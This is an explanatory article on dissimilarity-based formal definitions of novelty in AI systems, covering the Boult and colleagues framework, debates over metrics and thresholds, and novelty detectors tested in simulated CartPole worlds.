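# Computing dissimilarity-based definitions of novelty in learned representations

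## What do dissimilarity-based definitions of novelty say?

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether something a system encounters differs from what it has encountered before. The task arises for artificial agents because they are built from limited data and then used in places where other things turn up. An image classifier, for example, learns from a fixed collection of photographs, and a warehouse robot from some months in one building. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and open set recognition, mostly with a different working idea of "novel" for each. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, informally describe novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". On this view, novelty is relative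 to a system and a time, so the same photograph can be new to one system but not to another, or new to a system at one time but not later.

A dissimilarity-based definition specifies novelty precisely using a dissimilarity function and a novelty threshold, δ. The function assigns any two states a non-negative number that measures how different they are. A state is novel when its dissimilarity to every state in the record exceeds δ.

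The most general definition of this kind comes from *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. A longer version from 2020 has examples from more domains. The work was part of SAIL-ON, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on AI systems that must act in unfamiliar situations. The programme began in 2019 and is now complete, according to DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty*.

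Boult and colleagues offer a scheme for producing theories of novelty. Specifying the world, the observations, the dissimilarity functions and the thresholds gives a theory of novelty for one task, and any task admits infinitely many such theories. The definitions are implicit, so they test whether a given state is novel but do not generate novel states, just as the equation f(x, y) = 0 can be used to check whether a point lies on a curve but does not show how to draw it. Boult and colleagues see this as a strength, since any list of worlds and permitted transformations written in advance would itself be a closed world. Critics see a gap, because the definitions leave the functions unspecified. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024) collects attempts to specify them for simulated pole-balancing, image classification, handwriting recognition, text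 and the game of Monopoly.

### World, observation, agent state and experience

The framework begins with a world state, written w, a list of real numbers that describes the world at one moment. The "world" can be just the region of space and time that matters for the task, or even a finite set of items.

The agent never has direct access to the world state w. It receives an observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P maps world states to observations. The observation has at most as many numbers as the world state and usually far fewer, so P loses information. P covers the sensors and any processing of the signal before it reaches the agent, all of which Boult and colleagues treat as external to the agent. Replacing a camera changes P, and Boult and colleagues store the new settings of P in the world state.

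The agent has an internal state s. At each step, a state recognition function f takes the current observation and the previous internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. For a classifier, the action is the label it outputs. Boult and colleagues use N for the set of internal states in which the agent has concluded that the world is novel. N can be empty, in which case the agent cannot register novelty.

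The last of these is experience, E, the record of all world states encountered so far. The record lies outside the agent, and Boult and colleagues warn that it has nothing to do with what the agent remembers. An agent with no memory still has an experience in this sense, and the record includes features of the world that the agent could not have perceived.

For example, a robot with a black-and-white camera might sort boxes. The world state includes the position and colour of every box, the observation is a grey image, and the internal state might be a count of boxes per shelf. The experience is the series of actual box arrangements, including the colours, which the robot has never detected.

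### Three kinds of novelty

Boult and colleagues define world novelty first. Write w′ for the new world state and E for the experience up to the previous step. Then w′ is a world novelty if

min over all w in E of D_w(w, w′) > δ_w

where D_w is the world dissimilarity function and δ_w the world threshold. In words: find the experienced state that is least dissimilar to the new one, and check whether even that state is further off than the threshold. E has to stop at the previous step. If it already held w′, the minimum would compare w′ with itself, the result would normally be zero, and nothing could ever be novel.

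Because these definitions use the minimum dissimilarity, one close match makes a state familiar, however much the state differs from the rest of the record and however often the match occurred. As the record grows, the minimum can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, so with a fixed function and threshold a state can lose its novelty but never regain it. Boult and colleagues allow two ways around this. The dissimilarity function can take the whole experience as an additional input, and the description of the world can include probabilities, so that a change in how often things occur can be a world novelty even when every object has been seen before.

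The dissimilarity function also depends on the task. Two states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task can have dissimilarity zero. But Boult and colleagues advise care in deciding beforehand what is irrelevant, since a novel state may affect a task in unforeseen ways.

Observation novelty uses the same test with a different function and threshold, D_o and δ_o. D_o still takes two world states, but it passes them through the perceptual operator P before comparing them. A familiar scene can become novel again because P may change between observations. Boult and colleagues give the example of a transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a static scene the agent has already viewed.

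An observation is an agent novelty if f cannot match it to any internal state, or if f puts the agent into one of the states in N. This definition uses neither a dissimilarity function nor a threshold. An observation can be an agent novelty even if the agent is wrong about it. If the agent confidently mistakes a new kind of object for a known one, there is no agent novelty, however strange the object is.

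The definitions are independent, so they can disagree, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. Suppose the colour-blind robot's warehouse, where every earlier box was green, receives a red box of the same grey level. If the task makes colour matter, the box is a world novelty but not an observation novelty, which they call an imperceptible novelty. A faux novelty is a new observation of a world that is not new, such as static on the image of an ordinary shelf, provided that D_w disregards the condition of the camera. An ignored novelty is one in the world or the observation that the agent does not register. A unanimous novelty meets all three definitions.

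The framework measures harm separately from dissimilarity, using regret functions that compare the outcome of the agent's action with that of the best action. A world novelty with almost no regret is a "managed" novelty, however dissimilar it is from past states.

### Who can calculate what

Boult and colleagues assign world novelty to an oracle, an evaluator with access to the true world states and the world dissimilarity function. Only the oracle can see the experience as a record of world states. The agent gets observations as they arrive and rarely stores them all. It also lacks D_o, from which it could build f directly. In practice, as Boult and colleagues acknowledge, the agent is trying to learn such a function from data, or it runs on fixed rules that a programmer wrote as an approximation. An agent working alone can therefore judge only agent novelty, and it takes an oracle to establish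 whether that judgment agrees with the world. The designer of a simulator can act as the oracle, but no one has the full world state of a street or a hospital, so an evaluator there has to rely on labels that people attach to the data.

Under dissimilarity-based definitions, novelty is also relative to one agent's history, which makes systems harder to compare. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects that two agents cannot face the "same" novelty unless their prior experiences are identical. It instead defines novelty as a change to the environment, regardless of which agent is in it. The objection is fair for evaluation. Two agents can easily be given the same history in a simulator, but this is nearly impossible with two networks that different companies trained on different data. However, an environment-based definition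 does not address whether a deployed agent's own past has prepared it for the present input, and the paper grants that agent-based definitions are useful for that question.

### Why a dissimilarity and not a metric

The obvious candidate for D is a distance of the ordinary kind, and mathematicians have a strict notion of what that involves. Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues (2013), in *Good Recognition is Non-Metric*, list four properties of a metric d:

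- d(x, y) is never negative.
- d(x, y) is zero if and only if x and y are the same item.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

Boult and colleagues require only the first property. D can be a metric, a statistical or information-theoretic measure, or one of these combined with a hierarchy of categories. Their treatment of the task already violates the second property, because distinct states can have dissimilarity zero. To justify not requiring the rest, they cite two works as evidence that human perception and recognition are non-metric.

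In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Tversky (1977) tested whether people's judgments of similarity behave like distances, which are the same in both directions. He asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" while 3 chose the reverse. This preference could be a matter of idiom, so he also had two groups of 77 rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with each pair in the opposite order for the second group. The average rating was significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. He found the asymmetry again in a task without ratings, in which subjects saw two block letters in quick succession on a noisy screen and pressed a key for "same" or "different". When the lines of one letter were part of the other, as with F and E, subjects wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials if the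 fuller letter was the fixed standard, and in 12.4% if the sparser one was.

Tversky explained this with what he called the contrast model. Each object is a set of features, A for object a and B for object b, and the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

The function f measures how salient a set of features is (it is unrelated to the agent's recognition function), A∩B holds the features that both objects share, and A−B holds those that only a has. The weights θ, α and β vary with the task. Someone who judges how similar a is to b attends mainly to a, so α is larger than β, and features that only a has reduce the similarity more than equally salient features that only b has. China has more salient features of its own than North Korea does, at least for these students, so they judge China to be less similar to North Korea than North Korea is to China.

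Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is weaker. In his example, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is like Russia because of their politics in 1977, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Ratings cannot settle whether the inequality holds, since adding a large enough constant to every distance between different items will always make it hold. Scheirer and colleagues report that later trials by Tversky and Itamar Gati did find violations, but under an additional assumption about how distances along a line add up. Tversky did not want to discard symmetry, which he thought holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

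Scheirer and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one behind the novelty framework, took the question to computer vision. Among the 20 results then listed for a standard face-matching test, in which a program must decide whether two photographs show the same person, the best method with a true metric reached 85.65% accuracy and the best without one reached 93.30%. They then searched for triples of photographs whose scores broke the triangle inequality under each of three leading algorithms. They found such triples for all three, often for one algorithm and rarely for another. They also point out that a metric by definition compares things of the same type, whereas a recognition system mostly compares an input with a stored model built from many images.

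The face-matching comparison was not controlled. The non-metric methods tended to be newer, and the best of them used outside data, which may account for much of their lead. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that in some of the metric cases it is unclear whether the metric constraint helped or hurt, and they still recommend local metrics as components. None of the evidence concerns novelty, and it supports only the modest conclusion that requiring a metric from the start may rule out the function that works best. The novelty test doesn't need a metric anyway, since it requires only non-negative numbers and a minimum.

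The drawback of an asymmetric D is that the order of its arguments can determine whether a state counts as novel, because D can give a different value when the old and new states are swapped. The measure that Boult and colleagues built for a simulated pole-balancing task is asymmetric in this way.

Prijatelj and colleagues later described the world, the observations and the agent's internals with a single kind of space, which has a dissimilarity measure and a sequence of observations attached. This is simpler, but their formal notation assigns a number to a set of states, and a set has no order. Taken literally, the notation rules out asymmetric dissimilarities, which the earlier paper explicitly allowed.

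Tversky pointed out that the metric axioms are very weak, since the function that is 0 for identical items and 1 for all others satisfies them. With this function and any threshold below 1, the novelty test counts a state as novel whenever it is not an exact copy of an earlier state. Prijatelj and colleagues treat this as the simplest case, a check of whether an item belongs to the known set. The check works for letters of the alphabet but is useless for photographs, because no two are exactly alike and everything would be novel.

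### Encoders and feature spaces

Distances between raw pixel values can be a poor measure of how much the contents of two photographs differ. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and distances can be measured there. If the camera moves slightly to the left, nearly all the numbers change even though the cat in the picture is the same. Photographs of a cat and a small dog on the same lawn may differ in only a few of them.

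The usual remedy is an encoder, a trained neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. A typical vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. The vectors an encoder can produce lie in its feature space, also called the learned representation. Scheirer and colleagues write this step as a function from pixel values to features, and recognition then uses only the features. Training is meant to arrange the space so that the two pictures of the cat land close together and the dog lands farther away.

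If engineers fix an encoder in advance and place it between the camera and the agent, it is part of the framework's perceptual operator, and its feature vectors are the observations. If the agent trains the encoder and keeps updating it, the encoder is part of the agent, and the distance between two feature vectors is the agent's own substitute for D_o. A threshold on that distance then gives agent novelty, which may or may not coincide with novelty of the observation or the world.

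For example, suppose the encoder maps each state to two numbers, and the experience consists of two states, encoded as (0, 0) and (1, 0). The dissimilarity function is Euclidean distance and the novelty threshold is 1.5. A new state encoded as (0, 2) is at distance 2 from the first state and √5 ≈ 2.24 from the second. The minimum distance, 2, exceeds the threshold, so the new state is novel.

If the second feature is recorded in metres instead of half-metres, its values halve. The experienced states stay where they were, because their second coordinate is zero, and the new state moves to (0, 1). The distances become 1 and √2, about 1.41. The minimum is 1, so the state is not novel, although only the unit has changed. Boult and colleagues themselves point out that Euclidean distance between states depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with novelty.

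A new threshold cannot always restore the original classifications. For example, a second new state at (2.2, 0) is 1.2 from its nearest neighbour in the experience, (1, 0), and the rescaling does not change this distance because both states lie on the first axis. Before the rescaling, the state at (0, 2) was novel, with a minimum distance of 2, and the state at (2.2, 0) was familiar. Afterwards, their minimum distances are 1 and 1.2, so any threshold low enough to flag the first as novel also flags the second.

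## What do the frameworks leave open, and is that a fault?

Judging whether the state at (0, 2) was novel required choosing an encoder, a type of distance, a unit for each feature and a threshold, and changing one unit reversed the verdict. The definition gives no guidance on these choices. Some of the people who wrote it now consider this a defect. The usual defence is that any general theory of novelty has to leave such choices open.

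### The criticism

The bluntest version comes from Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, a paper on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Two of its five authors had also worked on the 2021 framework. They object that the framework declares the thresholds δ_w and δ_o "without providing any meaningful discussion" of how to estimate them. Measurements vary even when nothing in the world has changed, so a threshold has to sit above the ordinary variation, and the framework contains nothing on how to find out how large that is. They also object that the test compares each new state with every past state, which they call computationally impractical, and that the framework has no dissimilarity function for the agent itself, although a working detector needs one. They call the 2021 model a nice start, but neither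 operational nor precise. (An operational definition is one that someone can carry out as a procedure.)

They had a reason to emphasize the gap, because their paper offers a way to fill it. But they had to add 64 dissimilarity variables and a statistical method for turning them into thresholds before they could run a detector, which supports the complaint.

The dissimilarity function determines whether comparing a new state with all past states is impractical. A camera that records 30 frames a second has about 2.6 million frames after one day, so comparing each new frame with all of them takes about 78 million comparisons a second. If each frame is a feature vector of 512 numbers and the function is Euclidean distance, this takes about 40 billion multiplications a second, which one graphics processor can do. The more elaborate function in the 2021 paper requires simulating how two worlds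 develop, which would take too much computation at that rate.

The rest of the case comes from the 2021 paper itself. Under its framework, an agent working alone can use only agent novelty, the one definition that doesn't use dissimilarity. On this reading, the framework gives an engineer terms for describing a detector's mistakes but no way to build the detector.

Criticism of this gap from outside the group is hard to find. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART-Vision*, a survey of programs that recognise human actions in video, observe that the framework leaves the decision to the dissimilarity function and gives practitioners no concrete suggestion. But they think there is good reason for this, and Boult co-wrote the survey. The objection in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* was about comparing agents with different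 histories, not about this gap. The lack of outside criticism is weak evidence that the gap is harmless, since it may only mean that few people outside the DARPA programme have tried to use the definitions.

### The same gap in other definitions

A definition can avoid the oracle by starting from the agent's own representation. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) do this in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their running example is a hotel robot that greets known guests by name and has to detect a guest it has never met.

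They write h(x) for the agent's internal representation of an input x. In a neural network this would be the feature vector. The agent's experience is its training data, sorted into k classes, and T_i stands here for the data of class i. A function μ gives the novelty score of x relative to one class, and the score relative to all the training data is the smallest of these:

μ(h(x), h(T)) = min over i from 1 to k of μ(h(x), h(T_i))

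The input is novel if this score is at least a threshold γ, "such that x can be assigned a new class". This test resembles the one for world novelty, but uses classes in place of individual states, which can take much less computation. If each class is summarised by its average, a system with a thousand classes needs a thousand comparisons, however many photographs it learned from. The agent needs no oracle, since it has h and the training data.

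Liu and colleagues leave the choice of μ to the application and give no method for choosing γ. Their only suggestion for μ is the distance from the class mean, for classes whose data follow a Gaussian distribution.

One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows that their definition can give the right or wrong verdict depending on μ. They say that a chief executive's salary is an outlier among the salaries in a company but is not novel, because it is known. Suppose 999 employees earn 50,000 each and the chief executive earns 1,000,000. The mean is 50,950, and the chief executive's salary is 949,050 away from it. A salary of 500,000, which nobody in the company has ever earned, is only 449,050 away. If μ is the distance from the mean, any threshold that treats the chief executive's salary as familiar must treat the unseen one as familiar too. If μ is the distance to the nearest recorded salary,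 the chief executive's salary scores 0 and the unseen one scores 450,000, so a threshold of 100,000 gives the verdicts that Liu and colleagues want. This is not a mistake on their part, because they proposed the mean only for Gaussian data and these salaries are far from Gaussian.

Liu and Robertson are not independent sources, since both later contributed to the chapter on text in the collection edited by Boult and Scheirer. Other work from the same circle of researchers has the same gap. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) adapts the framework to video, with a dissimilarity measure that has "possibly" a threshold. It counts a state as novel when it is significantly dissimilar to the recorded ones, but leaves open how much dissimilarity is significant. In 2025, Prijatelj and colleagues merged the framework's three spaces into one and added the condition that "the space and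 measure capture the novelty of interest", but nearly all the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### The reply

The defence is that critics judge the frameworks as theories, when they are schemas that become theories only once someone supplies the missing definitions. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) makes a strong version of this argument, that nobody can construct a universal theory of novelty because every domain needs its own definition of a world state, of dissimilarity and of regret.

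A handwritten page can be used for three tasks: transcribing the text, identifying the writer, and identifying the page's overall appearance. Suppose a page by a known writer, with familiar words, has been filtered to look antique. If no earlier page looked like that, it is novel for the appearance task but familiar for the other two. A single function with a single threshold can't classify the same page as both novel and familiar, so the definition has to depend on the task in some way.

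No single dissimilarity function suits every task, but there could still be a general method for getting from a task to its function, and some researchers have tried to derive the dissimilarity from the task itself. The lack of a universal function also doesn't justify the frameworks' failure to explain how to set a threshold. Boult and colleagues write only that the threshold depends on the task and on what users require, which is true but gives users no way to calculate it.

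They also argue that the blanks are useful, since formalization "forces one to specify (or intentionally disregard)" each item. They report that filling in the schema for pole-balancing exposed problems they had not anticipated and led to new predictions, which they then tested. This is their own account, and nobody seems to have compared teams that used the schema with teams that did not. The benefit is still plausible, because someone who has to write down D_w and D_o separately will probably notice, for example, that the cart's sensors do not measure gravity.

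The handwriting paper shows both the benefit and its limit. For the world, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues use the labels that people attached to the images as the oracle, so a page is a world novelty for writer identification if its writer is new to the record. For the observations, they recommend Euclidean distance "or whichever distance measure suits the observational space". The schema required them to specify a function for the world, but they left the choice of function for the observations to the agent's designer.

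Some of the schema's content does not depend on which dissimilarity functions are chosen. Boult and colleagues predict that novelty will be harder to handle when the world and observation dissimilarities disagree. This can happen when a photograph shows several objects but is labelled for only one, because the evaluator judges only that object while the agent has the whole image. They expect the difficulty to grow if the labelled object is small. Researchers can test this prediction for any pair of functions, but they need to specify the pair first.

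The 2021 paper appeared in a conference track for "Blue Sky Papers", which is for ideas more than finished methods. As a proposal for how to organise research, it does not need a usable metric. Criticising it for lacking one is fairer when someone cites the framework as though it had settled what counts as novel.

### Can a definition without its functions be wrong?

A general theory can leave quantities open and still rule things out, but the novelty schema rules out much less than the axioms of probability do. Those axioms don't determine the chance of rain tomorrow, but they rule out a forecast of 70% for rain and 50% for no rain.

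The dissimilarity schema is compatible with any verdict on any unseen state. Given a record of experienced states and a set of new states outside it, someone could mark some of the new states as novel, even arbitrarily. We can define D(w, w′) as 1 if w′ is a marked state and w is a different state, and as 0 otherwise, and set the threshold to 0.5. The test then returns "novel" for marked states, whose dissimilarity to everything in the record is 1, and "familiar" for unmarked states, whose dissimilarity is 0. This reproduces the marks exactly, and D meets the framework's only requirements because it is never negative and is zero for identical states.

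So no unseen state can be a counterexample to the schema. If a critic objects that the definition counts a repainted shelf as novel, a defender can always answer that the critic chose the wrong D. The schema alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one verdict over another.

The frameworks still make two commitments. First, an exact repeat of a recorded state is familiar, provided that D gives zero for identical states. Second, with a fixed D and threshold, a familiar state always stays familiar. Someone might reasonably disagree with the second, because if a warehouse handled glass bottles once, ten years ago, the next bottle still counts as familiar. But this commitment disappears if D takes the whole experience as an input, since the dissimilarity between the two bottles can then rise over time.

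Once someone has specified a novelty function, others can sometimes show that it is wrong without knowing the right answer for any single case. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) applies this approach to systems that score the novelty of scientific papers. It treats a paper as novel only relative to a pool of earlier work. Each test changes the pool in a controlled way and checks whether the paper's score moves in the direction it should. The benchmark counts how often this happens over many papers, since a sound system may fail on an individual paper. Systems that fail the tests do not measure novelty adequately, but passing does not guarantee a good measure.

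Tests of this type rule out few choices of D under the minimum rule. For example, every fixed D, including the arbitrary one above, passes the test that a score must not rise when the pool grows, because adding items can never raise a minimum. Showing that a particular D is flawed requires evidence about what it measures.

Prijatelj and colleagues distinguish undetermined statements from undefined ones. An undetermined statement has a truth value that more information could reveal. An undefined statement, like a number divided by zero, lacks the description needed to give it meaning. "This box is novel" is undefined without a dissimilarity function and a threshold, and further observation cannot settle it. Once both are specified, the statement may still be undetermined because the evaluator has not seen the true world state.

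### Specified, evaluable and correct

The complaint that a framework has "no usable metric" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to ask three questions separately.

- Is the function specified? Two people given the same states should arrive at the same number and the same verdict, which requires the representation, the units and the threshold as well as the formula.
- Can someone evaluate it with the data and time they have?
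- Does the result agree with novelty in the world?

A function can be fully specified and still be out of reach. Someone could define the dissimilarity between two moments on a street as the Euclidean distance between the positions of all the objects in it, in metres, with a threshold of 5. This leaves little to argue about, but nobody has the positions of all the objects. In a simulator, the same function takes microseconds. (Some information measures are out of reach in a stricter sense, since no program could calculate them exactly even with complete data and unlimited time.)

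It also matters who has the specification. In the CartPole3D work, the team that built the detector received only the names of the novelty types, and later suspected it had misunderstood what the evaluators meant by "interaction".

Distance between raw pixel values is specified and easy to compute, but it can flag a familiar shelf as novel because the camera moved slightly. Calling that a false positive requires a standard for what is really novel, such as a simulator's world function or a set of labels. Without such a standard, as Boult, Windesheim and colleagues put it, "we never know the actual novelty".

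The standard is a choice, since a person has to supply D_w and δ_w. If a detector flags the antique-looking page, that is a false positive when the evaluator's labels cover only writers, but a correct detection when they cover appearance.

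## How has dissimilarity been computed for simple simulated worlds?

Boult and colleagues developed a dissimilarity function for CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a cart and can only push the cart left or right along a track.

The world state in CartPole includes gravity (9.8), the masses of the cart and pole, the length of the pole, the force of a push (10) and any constant horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). It also includes four changing quantities: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The perceptual operator gives the program only these four, so a change in gravity affects what the program perceives only through the motion of the cart and pole. An attempt fails when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 12 degrees.

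### Comparing two worlds from the same state

Boult and colleagues considered Euclidean distance between states but rejected it, partly because it depends on units. It also ignores how strongly each variable affects the motion and treats ordinary motion as a difference between worlds. The states of a cart at the left and right ends of its track are 4.8 apart in position alone, whereas a new horizontal force of 4 moves the world state by only 4. Even two fresh starts in the same world differ, because the simulator draws the starting values at random.

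Their measure instead compares how two worlds respond to the same push in the same situation. Write w for the familiar world, w′ for the new one and x′ for an observation made in the new one. Then

D_o(w, w′) = average of ‖P(T(M(w, x′), a\*)) − P(T(M(w′, x′), a\*))‖²

P is the perceptual operator, and T takes a world state and an action and returns the next world state. M(w, x′) is a copy of w in which x′ has overwritten the four observed quantities, while gravity, masses and forces stay as they were. The action a\* is what an optimal agent for the familiar world would do. The calculation goes as follows:

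1. Build an agent that plays optimally in w.
2. Run it in w′ and record the observation at every step.
3. For each recorded observation, set a copy of each world to it, so that both have the same cart position, pole angle and velocities.
4. Apply the agent's action to both copies and simulate one step of 0.02 seconds.
5. Subtract one resulting observation from the other and square the difference.
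6. Average over all the steps and over several random starts.

Suppose the cart is at rest with the pole upright, and the new world differs only in having a push force of 12 instead of 10. Under the simulator's standard equations, one push to the right gives the cart a velocity of 0.195 in the familiar world and 0.234 in the new one. The pole's angular velocity is −0.293 radians per second in the familiar world and −0.351 in the new one. The position and angle have hardly changed yet. The squared differences in the two velocities are about 0.0015 and 0.0034, so this step contributes about 0.005 to the average.

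Under this measure, two states from the same world always have dissimilarity zero, wherever the cart is. Finding the minimum in the novelty test therefore takes much less computation. If a million recorded states all come from one ordinary world, an oracle who knows this needs only one comparison. The units of hidden variables such as gravity no longer matter, because these variables affect the measure only through the motion they cause, but the units of the four observed quantities still do. If the simulator reported angular velocity in degrees per second, the step above would contribute about 11 instead of 0.005, and any threshold would have to change accordingly.

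Computing the measure requires the hidden parameters of both worlds and a simulator that the oracle can set to any observation, so an agent inside the new world cannot compute it. It also requires the optimal agent. In CartPole, a simple program comes close to optimal by simulating both pushes and picking the one that leaves the pole nearer to upright. For harder problems, Boult and colleagues allow any reference agent, but the dissimilarity then depends on which agent the oracle chooses.

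They varied the push force and the horizontal force and averaged over 20 random starts. In both cases the dissimilarity rose as the true value moved away from the value the agent assumed, but the two changes affected performance very differently. An agent that assumed a push force of 10 balanced the pole just as well when the real force was different, except at the extremes, where a push was either too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to throw the pole out of bounds at once. Wrong assumptions about gravity and pole length did no harm either. A horizontal force did hurt performance, and larger forces hurt it more. This is probably because the agent only chooses between left and right. Changing the strength of a push usually doesn't change which direction is right, but a steady force from one side can.

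This supports the framework's decision to measure regret separately. Boult and colleagues set no threshold in this example and count the changes as novelties because the dissimilarity is above zero. By that standard, a change in gravity from 9.8 to 9.81 is novel. A threshold of zero works only because this simulator has no noise.

### Sixty-four variables for a larger world

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues had to deal with noise in their CartPole3D work, and their detector could not look up the new world's parameters. The cart now moves on the floor of a closed room where balls bounce off the walls. The program can push the cart in four directions or leave it alone. The simulator has about 200 adjustable parameters, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The observation has 37 numbers when there are no balls: 6 for the cart, 7 for the pole and 24 for the corners of the room. Each ball adds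 6, up to a total of 73. The simulator can also produce images, but the researchers didn't use them.

The group that built the detector worked at a different organisation from the evaluators, who kept the novelties secret. Its dissimilarity function has 64 variables:

- 34 static variables, which are the smallest and largest starting positions of the objects in the room
- 9 dynamic variables, which are the smallest and largest velocities of the cart, pole and balls
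- 21 prediction errors, which are differences between a forecast of the next state and what actually happened.

The prediction errors are a practical form of the 2021 measure. The detector sets its own copy of the ordinary simulator to the current observation, applies the chosen push and compares the result with the next observation. The test world replaces the second simulator, so the detector doesn't need that world's hidden parameters. Its predictions are slightly wrong even when nothing in the world has changed, because the observations give only truncated positions and velocities, and many different internal states could produce the same reported cart position.

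The paper's description doesn't fully specify the function. The prediction errors it lists come to at most 19 numbers, not 21, so anyone reproducing the scores would have to work from the published code.

To model normal behavior, the group ran 3,000 episodes in the ordinary world and recorded only the first 40 steps of each. This excluded most collisions, which produce unusual readings even without novelty. For each variable, they fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 100 most extreme readings. The detector uses these distributions to estimate the probability that each new reading is abnormal, and adds up the probabilities at every step. Because single episodes were too noisy to reveal novelty reliably, the detector compares each episode's scores with those from normal episodes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability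 distribution differs from another), and accumulates the evidence over many episodes. An ad hoc rule raises the novelty probability further when the cart fails several times in a row.

This is quite different from the original definition, because 64 fitted curves replace the record of experienced states and there is no minimum over past states. An exact repeat of a recorded state can now count as novel, since a reading that was rare in the normal trials can score as abnormal when it recurs. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues accept that their function can flag a state that a direct comparison with the record would treat as familiar.

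### What the detector found and missed

The evaluators tested four subtypes of novelty: agents, actions, relations and interactions. "Agents" here means the balls and is unrelated to the framework's notion of agent novelty. Each subtype had three difficulty levels, with 30 random runs per level. A test consisted of 200 episodes, of which the first 20 to 40 were normal and the rest novel. An alarm before the change counted as a false positive and ruled out a correct detection.

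For comparison, the group built a second detector that used the same 64 variables and assumed each follows a Gaussian distribution. Its first version raised a false alarm in every test, so they changed it to ignore readings within three standard deviations of the mean. The table gives averages over the three difficulty levels. The last column is the share of tests in which the control program balanced the pole about as well as in the normal world.

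| Subtype | Detected (Weibull) | False positives (Weibull) | Detected (Gaussian) | False positives (Gaussian) | Normal balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1.00 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Actions | 1.00 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Relations | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | not reported | 0.99 |
| Interactions | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | not reported | 0.98 |

The Weibull detector needed about 4 episodes to detect a novelty in the agents subtype and about 9 in the actions subtype. For both, it also correctly reported the affected object and property every time, because the separate variables show which readings were abnormal.

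Boult, Windesheim and colleagues mention 200 trials in each run, which would make 6,000 per difficulty level. But the detection and false-positive rates for single levels are all multiples of one thirtieth, after rounding, which suggests that the effective number of tests per level was 30. If so, the relations score comes from 3 detections in 90 tests and the interactions score from one detection.

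The Gaussian detector's two rates add up to 1 for both agents and actions, so it never missed a novelty of either kind and all its failures were early alarms. It was also faster than the other detector, with an average delay of 2.7 episodes instead of 3.8 for agents, and 4.9 instead of 8.6 for actions. It was therefore more sensitive, and a higher threshold might have removed some of its false alarms. The group attributes the Gaussian detector's errors to the shape of the data. Some variables have many more extreme values than a Gaussian allows, which produces false alarms. Others have hard limits, such as the walls, and small balls can get nearer to a wall than any ball in the normal trials without leaving the Gaussian range. This explanation is plausible, but the test ran each detector at only one setting.

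The Gaussian detector's scores of zero for relations and interactions are odd. The detector raised false alarms in about a quarter of the other tests within the first 20 to 40 episodes. At that rate, it should also have raised false alarms by chance in the 160 or more episodes after the change, and the scoring would have counted them as detections.

### Why it missed half of the subtypes

The group's first explanation for the misses is that relation and interaction novelties hardly affected the task, so there was little to detect. With these novelties, the pole stayed up about as long as before, both for their program and for a separately trained neural network. This can't be the whole reason, because the detector caught every case of the agents subtype even though balancing stayed normal in 93% of those tests.

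The choice of variables is a better explanation. *CartPole Domain*, the public description of the test environment, lists novelties with the same four subtype names and three difficulty levels, so these are probably the ones used in the tests. In the agents subtype, the balls travel along a line at a set distance from the centre, which should show up in their starting positions, and the static variables record those directly. In the actions subtype, the simulator gives some of the balls an initial push towards the cart, which affects their velocities and causes collisions.

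The relation novelty makes the walls bouncier, so a ball gains speed at each bounce, by 5 to 15% at the easy level and 35 to 45% at the hard one. The group based its model of normal behaviour on 40 steps (0.8 seconds), in which a ball has time for perhaps one or two bounces. The group had expected "relations" to mean changes such as a tilted floor or different friction, which would have altered the motion of the cart and pole from the first step. It detected the novelty only at the hard level, and suspects that noise in the forecasts hid weaker changes.

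The interaction novelty is harder to explain. The group later guessed that it involved the balls affecting one another, which the detector could not register because it merges the data from all balls into one set of values. *CartPole Domain* does include a sample novelty of this kind, in which objects attract each other, but the test novelty it lists is a force that attracts the pole to the balls. If the evaluators used that one, the 64 variables already included the relevant ones, since a force on the pole changes its motion and therefore the prediction error. The detector would then have missed the novelty because of noise, and keeping a separate record for each ball would not fix that.

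"Hard" in these tests seems to mean that the pole is harder to balance, not that the novelty is harder to detect. The paper describes the hard novelties as the ones with the smallest world dissimilarity, but in *CartPole Domain* the hard settings are the largest changes. The results are consistent with the hard novelties being the larger changes, since the detector took 15 episodes to notice the easy action novelty and 4 to notice the hard one, and it found relation novelties only at the hard level.

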